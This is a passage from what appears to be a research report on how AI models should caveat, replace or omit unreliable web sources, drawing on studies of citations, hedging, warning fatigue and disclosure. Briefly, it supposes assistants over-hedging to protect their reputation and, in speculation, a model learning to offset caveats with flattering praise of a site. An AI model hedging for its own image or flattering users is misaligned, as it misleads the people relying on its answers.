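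Independent raters agree about the clearest cases. Aslett and colleagues report that NewsGuard gave an unreliable rating to 88% of the sites on other researchers' list of fake-news publishers, and a reliable rating to 99% of the mainstream sites on a list from Microsoft. The ratings are therefore unlikely to reflect only one company's opinions, although raters from similar backgrounds could share a bias. The two lists also leave out harder cases, such as a partisan site that publishes accurate but one-sided local news.

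Letting the public rate sources would address the complaint that a small group of experts decides which ones are reliable. Celadin and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings from the public and from experts agreed closely. But in their own experiment, the public's ratings had half as much effect on false headlines as experts' ratings did. People also tend to distrust outlets they haven't heard of, which would hurt good new ones, and interested parties can manipulate public ratings to damage a competitor.

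An assistant can avoid part of this dispute by giving the fact behind a rating instead of the score. A user who distrusts NewsGuard can still check that the Russian government owns TASS. The caveat should also explain why the ownership matters, for instance by saying that TASS has published false claims in support of the Kremlin. Otherwise, some users will see a government's backing as a reason to trust TASS.

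## How do people react to links and expressed doubt in an assistant's answer?

People trust an assistant's answer slightly more when it has links, and usually slightly less when it expresses doubt. Neither reaction depends much on whether the answer is right. Few people open the links, so most never find out whether a source supports what the assistant wrote.

No published experiment has tested an assistant's caveat about a named source, so these reactions are the nearest evidence. The assistant itself expresses the doubt, but about its own answer, and users might respond differently to a warning about a website.

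### Links raise trust, even when some are bad

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but one group also saw links to references. People rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12.

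For seven of the questions, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link in the answer with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in those answers was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. They conclude that even invented references create trust, but this goes a little further than their test, because the other links in each answer still worked.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations raised people's trust in an assistant's answers even when the citations were random, though relevant ones raised it more. In the study, 303 people each asked an assistant ten questions of their own, and the answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant web pages as citations, while others got random pages left over from earlier participants' questions. Five citations raised trust no more than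 one did.

The random citations lost their advantage when people checked them. Answers with random citations that people had checked scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference could be due to chance. Checking only required hovering the mouse over a number to see the web address, but only 83 of the 197 people who saw citations ever did it, and they checked 193 of 1,976 answers. These people may already have been suspicious, so seeing the address may not be what lowered their trust.

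This kind of check catches links that are off topic, such as a football page under an answer about vaccines. An unreliable source would usually pass because its topic fits the answer, as when a natural-health site appears under an answer about turmeric.

Links help people more when they lead to accurate pages. All the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and relevant, and they helped people judge both right and wrong answers. When the assistant gave no explanation, sources raised agreement with its correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with its wrong ones. Sources helped less when the answers included an explanation, as most assistants' answers do. They lowered agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% and barely changed agreement with right ones.

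Part of this benefit came from sources that contradicted the assistant. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled it for this reason. Users won't find such a contradiction when the assistant has taken a false claim from the source it cites, so a link to an unreliable site makes the answer more credible without helping them discover the mistake.

### Doubt lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike

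Li and Aral also tested expressed doubt by colouring statements in the answers shown to a different group. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere on the web, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. On average, the colours lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than links raised it.

Li and Aral write that trust falls "whether that confidence is high or low", but no answer in the experiment was marked only in green. Participants trusted answers marked only in orange 0.34 points less than answers marked in both colours. If they saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by roughly 0.33 points, and the two colours together barely lowered it.

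If so, an assistant might keep most of the user's trust in an answer by saying which statements it could confirm and which it couldn't. However, people rated the whole answer, so we don't know whether they doubted the orange statements in particular.

The colours didn't make people look more closely at the answers. Participants typically spent about 50 seconds on each question, but about five seconds less when the answer was coloured. They also clicked less, but this is weak evidence about their use of sources, because the coloured answers had no links and the researchers counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions.

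Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several ways of expressing doubt on 5,151 Americans who use AI. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of an assistant's answer to one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates, or what dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol to take. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one.

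Most of the answers also indicated high or low confidence with a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a prominent speech bubble, or a sentence with source icons. The researchers assigned these indicators at random, so a wrong answer was as likely as a right one to be marked as high confidence.

People rated the accuracy of low-confidence answers at 3.62 out of 5 and that of high-confidence answers at 3.77, a small gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap between wrong and right answers was almost exactly the same, with averages of 3.62 and 3.77. The wrong answers scored above the middle of the scale even though they included a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

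Low confidence lowered ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Expressing doubt therefore improves people's judgement only if the assistant doubts its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Using the 0.15-point effect, the improvement is roughly:

added gap between right and wrong answers = 0.15 × (share of wrong answers doubted − share of right answers doubted)

If an assistant expressed doubt about all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers would double, from about 0.15 points to 0.3. Expressing doubt about 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones would widen the gap by only 0.03 points, and expressing doubt about every answer would not widen it at all.

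Other research has found the same drawback. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output made people rely less on its wrong answers but also reject more of its correct ones.

After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right. The differences between the types of indicator then disappeared, and people's trust depended mostly on whether the assistant had been correct. Caveats may still matter in ordinary use, because a user who asks about turmeric isn't told right afterwards whether the answer was correct, and she may act on her first impression.

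People were also harsher on an assistant that had been confidently wrong. One interviewee told the researchers that after a low-confidence mistake, "at least I understood that it was low confidence". Another said that a confident mistake would probably make him stop using AI. Hedging can therefore protect an assistant's reputation even when it doesn't help the user, which gives AI companies a reason to do too much of it. (Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes one of these assistants.)

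### How "unsure" can make a false claim more believable

Expressing doubt about a claim can make people believe it more. In a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people who saw a language model's verdicts on news headlines were more likely to believe a false headline when the model's verdict was uncertain. They were also less likely to believe a true headline when the model wrongly labeled it false.

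The first result seems to conflict with the finding that low confidence lowers ratings of an answer, possibly because people start from different expectations. They generally expect an assistant's answer to be right, so any doubt lowers their opinion of it. But many false headlines look far-fetched, and a sceptical reader who sees "unsure" takes it as a sign that the headline is more likely to be true than she thought.

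Suppose a reader takes "unsure" to mean that a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and moves her own estimate halfway towards that figure. An estimate of 80% would fall to 65%, and an estimate of 20% would rise to 35%.

A vague caveat could have the same effect on a user's opinion of a source. A user who assumes that a natural-health site is mostly nonsense may think better of it after the assistant says that its evidence is "mixed". Saying "This claim is false" doesn't carry that risk unless the user distrusts the assistant.

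The experiment is two years old, and better models should give fewer wrong verdicts, but people still follow the mistakes that remain. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, released in 2024, to answer deliberately hard questions. When its wrong answers came with an explanation and no sources, people agreed with 82.8% of them. A better model also wouldn't change how a sceptical reader interprets "unsure".

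### How rarely people open a source

People say they check assistants' answers. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, only 39 said they never did, and reviewing the assistant's sources was one of the most common methods. Experiments that record people's behaviour find much less checking.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to write a short essay on a controversial policy with an assistant's help and to use credible, accurate information. The assistant showed its sources in one of four layouts, or not at all. Most people never opened a source. Average clicks per person ranged from 0.32, when hovering over a citation showed its details, to 0.85, when users had to expand a list to see them.

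People looked at source details that were already on the screen. When the title, website and a short extract appeared below or beside the answer, people moved the mouse over them about 25 times on average, compared with four or five times when the details were hidden. Some of those movements were probably accidental, since the mouse is more likely to cross larger items by chance.

Sources may persuade people who never open them. People who saw source details beside the answer changed their agreement with the claim in the essay topic more than people who saw no sources. This could be a chance result, because there were only about 80 people per layout and many outcomes were tested, but it fits the other evidence that visible links make an answer more convincing.

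In a second experiment in *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) gave people more reason to open sources. The 372 participants had to watch a video showing how to view and verify the sources, then write an essay citing at least four.

| Where source details appeared | Sources opened per person | Total time spent reading them | Citations in the essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a list the user had to expand | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
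| In a card when the user hovered | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| Below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Beside the answer | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

In three of the four layouts, the average number of citations in an essay was at least twice the average number of sources its writer opened. The typical writer opened fewer sources than the average suggests, because the number varied so widely between people that a few of them must have accounted for much of the total.

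People also seem to click on sources more when they are being watched. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people using ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud. These participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The rate for people using an assistant at home is probably closer to the lower figure or well below it, since Pew found that people clicked on links in Google's AI summaries on only 1% of visits.

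Nearly all users would therefore miss a warning that appears only after they open a site. They are more likely to see a caveat in the answer or on the card that shows the source's title. The hover-card layout had the fewest clicks in both experiments, so the card may be all that a user reads about the source.

### Does "check this yourself" protect the user?

Assistants often follow an uncertain answer with advice to verify it. This advice protects users only if they act on it and checking brings them closer to the truth, and the evidence on both points is discouraging.

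Warren and colleagues included advice to consult other sources, such as a gardening resource, in some of their low-confidence answers. But participants saw only a screenshot and had nothing to check, so the experiment couldn't show whether the advice works.

Biswas and Lin sorted users' replies in real conversations by whether they accepted the assistant's answer, asked it for support, or disputed it. Users asked or disputed in 28.7% of the replies. They did both more often when the answer contained uncertain language, and the link was slightly stronger for asking than for disputing. This is only a correlation, since assistants probably express more doubt in answers that users would have queried anyway. "Asking" also included replies such as "Are you sure?", which check the answer only with the assistant that expressed the doubt.

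Whether people check an assistant's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. For one question, participants had to identify the individual man-eating animal that had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot sometimes said it was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a group of species. Participants could look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

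People still accepted wrong answers that they could have checked. Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing, and their existing trust in chatbots predicted how much they checked better than the features of the answers did. If this holds for assistants in general, most people who follow advice to check would have checked without it.

Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half a warm one, and those with the warm one agreed with wrong answers more often. A warm assistant may therefore have to state its doubts more firmly to make users equally cautious.

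Opening a cited source seems to help if the source is accurate, though people often still get the answer wrong. When the assistant in Kim and colleagues' experiment was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the sources they were shown.

People opened a source for about 25% of the wrong answers. If a caveat doubled that to 50%, and opening a source caused the whole difference in accuracy between people who opened one and people who didn't, overall accuracy on those questions would rise from about 27% to 31%. This estimate is generous, because careful people are more likely to open a source.

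Advice to verify a claim can mislead users when the cited source is unreliable. If an assistant cites a natural-health site for a claim about cartilage and adds "please verify this", the obvious way to verify it is to open the site, which repeats the claim at greater length.

Searching elsewhere can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Aslett and colleagues (separate from their work on source ratings) that reports five experiments on searching online to evaluate news. Searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

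Web search has helped more with medical questions. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues also describe, people who searched the web were less likely to agree blindly with an AI's answers and were more accurate. But overall, people with access to the AI still did worse than people without it.

The type of question could explain the difference. Many reliable pages cover established medical facts, while almost all the articles about a new false story may repeat it. Assistants also struggle when reliable coverage is scarce, as the audits of propaganda and newly invented companies showed. Advice to check an answer is therefore least useful on the questions where an assistant is most likely to need to give it.

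In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI system were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. The experiment probably overstated the benefit of a second assistant, because the researchers had planted the errors in their own chatbot and another system was unlikely to repeat them. In normal use, two assistants may find the same bad page, as when ChatGPT and Copilot both cited the Ballot Brief in their election answers.

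Better advice would tell the user where to look. If the assistant says "Compare this with the arthritis charity's page" and links to it, she can check with one click, without having to pick a good search result. No experiment here tested such a specific instruction, but it avoids the two risks of general advice, that she will return to the bad source or find another like it.

### Specific doubt or vague hedging?

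The evidence favours specific doubt with a reason, although no experiment has directly compared the two in a caveat on a source.

People interpret vague expressions of confidence differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about statements such as "85% confidence". Some thought the figure meant the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the assistant had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages to simple labels because numbers seemed more exact, but in the experiment people trusted answers with percentages less than those with simple labels.

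"This site sells the supplement it recommends" leaves much less to interpret, and the user can check it.

General statements about AI seem to have very little effect on trust. Before seeing any answers, one group in Li and Aral's experiment read a short account of how Google's AI works, including its strengths and its tendency to misinterpret sources. Their average trust was within about 0.01 points of that of people who hadn't read it. A purely negative account might have had more effect, but orange marks on particular statements lowered trust far more than this one did.

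People also respond to flaws they can see. Three of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictions, and they may have differed from the others in other ways, but several participants mentioned the Brazilian figures as a reason for rejecting the answer.

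The main evidence against giving reasons comes from Warren and colleagues. Some of their low-confidence answers gave a reason, such as "Not many sources list these same instructions", but this didn't lower perceived accuracy detectably more than a bare "low confidence" label did. Kaiser and colleagues' search warnings also worked no better when they explained more, though most people turned back either way.

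The sentences Warren and colleagues tested gave weak reasons for doubt, so their result isn't strong evidence against giving a good one. They didn't specify which instruction was doubtful or what other sources recommended instead. The physics version only suggested that there might be disagreement "in the math world", which is little reason to doubt a simple calculation.

Answers that combined such sentences with source icons did score highest when people rated how well the assistant had helped them evaluate its accuracy, averaging 3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.34 for the speech bubble. The icons may explain part of the difference, and the ratings don't show whether people judged accuracy correctly.

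Giving a specific reason for doubt can direct people's doubt to the right place, even if it persuades no more of them than a vague hedge. A vague hedge may make them doubt good sources too, as general warnings do. An assistant could instead name the doubtful claim and suggest another source: "This site sells turmeric capsules, and its claim that turmeric rebuilds cartilage isn't supported by evidence. The arthritis charity's page covers the same question."

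A specific caveat can also be wrong, and a false reason may be more convincing than a vague hedge. An assistant that invents a commercial motive for an honest charity would do more damage than one that says it isn't sure. An assistant with no specific reason for doubt can say what it couldn't find, such as who runs the site. This is more useful than "please verify" because the user learns what to look for.

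## Does a caveat last, and does it survive repetition and a recommendation?

A caveat probably loses much of its effect within a week or two, and users probably stop noticing caveats they see often. Recommending the source in the same answer is likely to weaken the caveat further. These are inferences from experiments on persuasive messages, news headlines, computer security warnings and advisers with conflicts of interest.

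### Remembering the claim and forgetting the warning

A message from a distrusted source can become more persuasive over time, because people remember the message but forget the warning about its source or stop connecting the two. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Researchers first noticed it during the Second World War, when they found that a US Army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

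A user might read on the natural-health site that turmeric rebuilds cartilage, and discount the claim because the assistant told her the site sells supplements. A month later she may remember the claim but not where she read it.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data in which people received a persuasive message along with a reason to distrust it. Researchers measured agreement with the message soon afterwards and again after an average of 18 days. On average, the message did not regain any real influence over that time. Agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations, but it rose by the same amount among people who had never seen the message.

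A rebound of about 0.25 standard deviations did appear when the warning came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about it, for example because the topic affected them. There was no rebound when the warning came first. A late warning therefore wears off for attentive readers like a user asking about her own knee.

Few people remembered the late warnings. In the nine data sets that recorded this, 0% to 8.4% of people recalled the warning at the follow-up. In the two data sets where the warning came first, 8% and 36% recalled it.

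A late warning seems to start with an advantage and then lose it, so this finding doesn't mean that an early warning protects people better. When attentive people got a late warning, the message at first moved them by only 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 in the other data sets. The later rise of 0.25 brings their total to 0.36, though this sum is rough because the figures come from partly different data sets. The typical study also had only 27 people in the group that received the warning, and nearly all of them were students.

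### How long do warnings on headlines work?

Two experiments on headlines measured belief after a delay, and their results differ on the best time to warn people. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues had 2,683 people rate the accuracy of 36 headlines, half of them true. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, a third saw it just after giving their rating, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

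Tags shown after the headline reduced mistakes a week later by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside it reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown before it made little difference, with mistakes rising 6.6% in one experiment and falling 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think people store both the false claim and its correction, and that the correction fades. A tag shown just after someone guesses works as feedback, which people remember better.

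*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) found a small advantage for warning people first. Participants rated 15 headlines, three of which the researchers had invented. Some people had to click through a warning to see a false headline, some saw a warning underneath it, and some learned that it was false only after rating it.

At first, people who got the early warning rated false headlines that suited their politics 1.28 points lower on a five-point scale than people who hadn't been warned yet. Two weeks later, the gap between these groups on the political headlines was 0.14 points, which could be chance. The early warning still did better than the one under the headline, by 0.29 points. Across all groups, people ended up believing an average of 1.36 of the three invented stories.

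A fifth of the participants also said they had seen at least one of these stories outside the survey, which was impossible. Their belief in the stories rose more than the other participants' did.

The first experiment is the better guide to how long a warning lasts because it was much larger and had a control group. Everyone in Grady's experiment eventually got a warning, so it can't show whether the warnings did any good after two weeks. But neither experiment tests timing in a setting much like an assistant's answer, since readers don't usually rate each claim before the correction arrives. Brashier and colleagues acknowledge that late tags may lose some of their advantage when people are only scrolling.

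### Claims that survive a correction

A false claim can affect people's reasoning even after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* sets out one explanation. People build a mental picture of events as they read. If they already know that the source is unreliable, they build that doubt into the picture. If they find out later, they store the doubt separately, and its link to the claim soon weakens. The researchers expected 45 minutes to be long enough for the link to weaken.

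Sometimes a warning fails immediately. In an experiment described in Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States (281 million at the time). The students first saw a suggested figure of either 422 million or 141 million. Some were told that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low, and others that it was random or might be biased.

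The students' answers followed the suggested figures, and none of the warnings had a significant effect. If an assistant repeats a supplement seller's figure for how much turmeric reduces pain, a caveat about the seller may not stop the figure from influencing how much relief the user expects, so leaving it out would be safer.

### Seeing the same kind of warning too often

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. When people see a warning again, the brain compares it with a stored model of the earlier one and gives it less attention if the two match. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning.

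Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the process for longer, scanning people's brains and tracking their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline. The researchers then ran a three-week experiment in which people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings much less by the end.

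Changing how the warnings looked slowed the decline in both experiments. The varied warnings had a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) says that people heeded warnings "20 percent more of the time" when their appearance changed slightly.

If a red background makes people heed a permission warning, at least part of the problem must be attention, because the background adds no information about the app's risk. This result helps to rule out the explanation that people ignore these warnings only because they have installed many apps without harm and judge the risk to be low.

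People who have stopped paying attention to a warning may also miss a change in its content. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession. When its content changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to a third. An assistant that writes "this site may have a particular perspective" under ten harmless sources could lose the user's attention before it reaches a source that sells fake medicine.

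*When information security depends on font size* notes that people may tune out even a new warning if it looks like familiar notifications. An assistant's caveat could have this problem the first time it appears if it has the same cautious tone as the assistant's standing notice.

An assistant could vary the wording of its caveats, but we don't know whether that alone would hold people's attention. The security experiments changed the appearance of warnings but not their wording, and a sentence among similar sentences stands out less than a red box does.

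The only experiment here on where to place AI disclaimers is too weak to settle the question. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages about finance, health and AI. Each passage had a general disclaimer at the top, at the end in small or bold type, or not at all. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

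The ratings are hard to trust because people gave an average influence score of 3.12 out of 5 even with no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the highest-scoring disclaimer. The participants were also mostly young and highly educated, and nobody measured whether they had read the disclaimers.

### When the adviser is also the one who warns

An assistant that recommends a site and warns about it sends the user two signals. The closest research is on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest, such as a doctor who recommends a drug and mentions that its maker pays her. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can leave patients and clients worse off, even though it should help them discount biased advice.

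In one experiment, 147 students either guessed the value of jars of coins or advised the guessers. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while guessers saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. Guessers in one group read, in large bold type under the advice, that the adviser was paid for high guesses.

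The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain gives these results:

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, because advisers raised their suggestions by another $4.00 when the guesser knew about their incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but too little. With disclosure, the advice was $7.68 higher and the guesses were $3.93 higher than in the group whose advisers were paid for accuracy, so about half of the exaggeration still ended up in the guesses.

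With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice made up for it. But individual guesses were further from the truth than without disclosure, probably because the note gave people reason to distrust the advice but nothing to believe instead. A user who gets a caveat but no better source is in the same position.

Cain's second experiment addressed the undervaluing problem by using four Pittsburgh houses, which people could value fairly well. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who were paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 when they didn't disclose this incentive and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time the guessers discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, but Cain reports a similar effect on people's pay.

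He and his colleagues give two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it. A client who is told that her adviser earns a bonus may hear this as a request for a favour. She may also worry that saying no would look like an accusation, a fear that Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) call insinuation anxiety.

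Disclosure has worked better in some other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results disagree, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms seem to limit the harm in some experiments. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. This is reasonable, since real bias is often unintentional, but Cain is defending his own finding. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

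Disclosure can therefore cause harm, but does not always. The finding that people discount biased advice too little is better supported than the finding that disclosure makes advisers behave worse, because the first agrees with the experiment on suggested figures and with decades of similar research.

### Which of these effects could apply to an assistant?

Listeners are the ones who discount advice too little, so this should happen whether the adviser is a person or a model. The user has to judge how much a supplement seller's interests have distorted the seller's health advice, and she knows no more about the right correction than the students did with the coin jars.

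The pressure people feel to do an adviser a favour should mostly disappear when the adviser is an AI assistant. That pressure depends on sympathy for someone who would lose money, or on fear of offending them, and an assistant loses nothing when the user ignores a link.

Moral licensing depends on guilt, so there is little reason to expect it in a model, but it could affect the company that develops one. Developers who know that the assistant will add a caveat may feel less need to keep bad sources out of its search results. Strategic exaggeration requires a motive in people, but training might produce something similar in a model. If users reward answers that sound helpful, a model could learn to offset each caveat with warmer praise for the site. Both possibilities are speculation.

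A warning can also improve people's opinion of whoever gives it. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more, although less so when they thought carefully about it. One of Todkar's participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. A user might reason that an assistant careful enough to mention the supplement sales must have had good grounds for recommending the site anyway.

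### Four predictions about caveats

All four predictions are inferences from research on other kinds of warning.

A caveat should work better before the link than after it. This is an inference from the sleeper-effect studies, where early warnings didn't wear off, and from the small advantage in Grady's experiment. Also, a user who clicks straight away may never read a caveat that follows the link. The larger headline experiment suggests the opposite, but it tested verdicts on single claims. An assistant may be able to follow both findings by warning about the site before the link and correcting any specific claim immediately after stating it.

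A caveat should last longer if it gives the reason for distrusting the source. This is an inference about memory. The phrase "the site that sells turmeric capsules" connects the warning to both the site and the claim, so remembering either may bring the warning back, whereas "use with caution" is tied to neither. Specific reasons also differ from one source to the next, so readers might be slower to tune them out.

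Users will probably pay more attention to caveats that are rare. This is an inference from the security studies, but Brashier and colleagues also suggest that "false" tags may be more memorable when infrequent, because they are more surprising. An assistant that makes caveats rare by leaving bad sources unmarked risks the implied truth effect. A better way to make them rare is to show fewer bad sources and drop caveats about trivial faults.

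If the source comes up again later in the conversation, repeating the caveat should help. The most direct evidence for this inference is a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and Albarracín include in their analysis. When people were reminded of the distrusted source just before the delayed test, their agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Without the reminder, it rose by 0.11. Both figures have wide margins of error, so the difference could be chance. More recently, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested repeating a warning about misleading climate claims ten days after people first read it, and concluded that boosters aimed at memory make the warning's protection last longer.

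A repeated caveat should probably be short and worded differently, since an identical sentence is easier to ignore. "That's the site that sells the capsules" may be enough. If the user comes back a week later in a new conversation, the assistant should give the full warning again, because it may have no record of the first one and she may not remember it.

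## When should an assistant leave out, replace or caveat a source?

An assistant should usually replace an unreliable source when a better one meets the same need. A caveat makes more sense when the user needs that particular source, for example because she asked for it by name or is studying it. When nothing better exists, whether to caveat the source or leave it out depends on how much good and harm it could do.

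### What the user gains and risks

The five possible responses differ in how much of the source's useful content reaches the user and how much harm the source does.

| Response | What the user gains | What she risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it out | Protection from its false claims | Missing its accurate content, or finding the site later without a warning |
| Replace it | Similar information from a better source | A replacement that doesn't quite meet her need |
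| Show it silently | Everything useful in the source | All of its harm, because nothing tells her to be careful |
| Show it with a caveat | The useful content and a reason for caution | The harm that the caveat fails to prevent |
| Recommend it with a caveat | The same, plus help in choosing what to read | More reliance on the source, and possibly a weaker caveat |

Leaving a source out protects the user only if she wouldn't find it anyway. Recommending it makes more people rely on it, which increases both its benefit and its harm. If the recommendation also weakens the caveat's effect, as seems likely, the harm increases more than the benefit.

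### A rule for weighing benefit against harm

Let V be the benefit of showing a source without comment, and H the harm, measured in the same units. If a caveat removes a share r of the harm, showing the source with the caveat is worth:

V − (1 − r)H

Leaving the source out is worth 0. Replacing it is worth B, the benefit of the best replacement minus any harm the replacement does. The assistant should choose whichever response is worth most.

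A possible starting value for r, the share of harm a caveat removes, is 0.28, because fact-check labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6%. Without a caveat, a source is worth showing only if its benefit, V, is greater than its harm, H. With this caveat, it is worth showing if V is greater than 0.72H. The caveat therefore makes a source worth showing only when its benefit is between 72% and 100% of its harm. Below that range, the assistant should leave the source out.

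A good replacement raises the bar further. Suppose the natural-health site in the turmeric example has a benefit of 6 and a harm of 5, and a drier hospital guide is worth 3 (all invented numbers). With a caveat, the site is worth 2.4, so the guide is the better choice. Changing one number at a time can reverse this:

| Change | V | H | r | Site with caveat | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
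| None | 6 | 5 | 0.28 | 2.4 | Replace |
| More useful site | 8 | 5 | 0.28 | 4.4 | Caveat |
| Less harmful site | 6 | 3 | 0.28 | 3.8 | Caveat |
| Stronger caveat | 6 | 5 | 0.50 | 3.5 | Caveat |
| More harmful site | 6 | 10 | 0.28 | −1.2 | Replace, or leave out if there is no replacement |

The caveat is better than the replacement when r is greater than 1 − (V − B)/H, which is 40% at the original values. A developer therefore only needs to know whether r is above or below 40%.

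### How much harm does a caveat prevent?

Nobody has measured r for an assistant's caveat. A typical caveat probably removes less than 28% of the harm, because it is less specific than a fact-check label and users may overlook or forget it.

Harm also doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to belief. A user who becomes somewhat less convinced that turmeric rebuilds cartilage may still buy the capsules, and then the caveat has saved her no money. Or that small doubt may stop her from buying them, which prevents the whole loss. The formula also leaves out any effect of the caveat on her trust in the sources that don't have one.

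A caveat can also reduce a site's benefit by making the user doubt what the site gets right. If she discounts every claim by 28%, whether true or false, the site is worth 0.72(V − H). At the original values that is 0.72 points, compared with 1 point without the caveat. A uniform discount like this can never make a source worth showing if it wasn't already. A caveat can do that only if it makes the user doubt the false claims more than the true ones.

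### Four common cases

If a better source exists, the assistant should normally use it and not mention the worse one. The hospital guide answers the same question about turmeric without leaving the user to work out which of the natural-health site's claims to ignore. If the worse source has something the better one lacks, such as a patient's account of living with knee pain, the assistant can include it for that and take the medical claims from the hospital guide.

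If the user asks for an unreliable source by name, leaving it out achieves little, because she can find it in seconds and would then get the full harm without a warning. At the original values, a caveat would reduce the harm by 1.4 points (28% of 5) compared with her finding the site alone. The assistant should give her the site and say once, specifically, what is wrong with it. This doesn't apply to fake shops, because a shopper who asks for the Stüssy shop hasn't asked for a site that imitates it. The assistant should link only to the real one.

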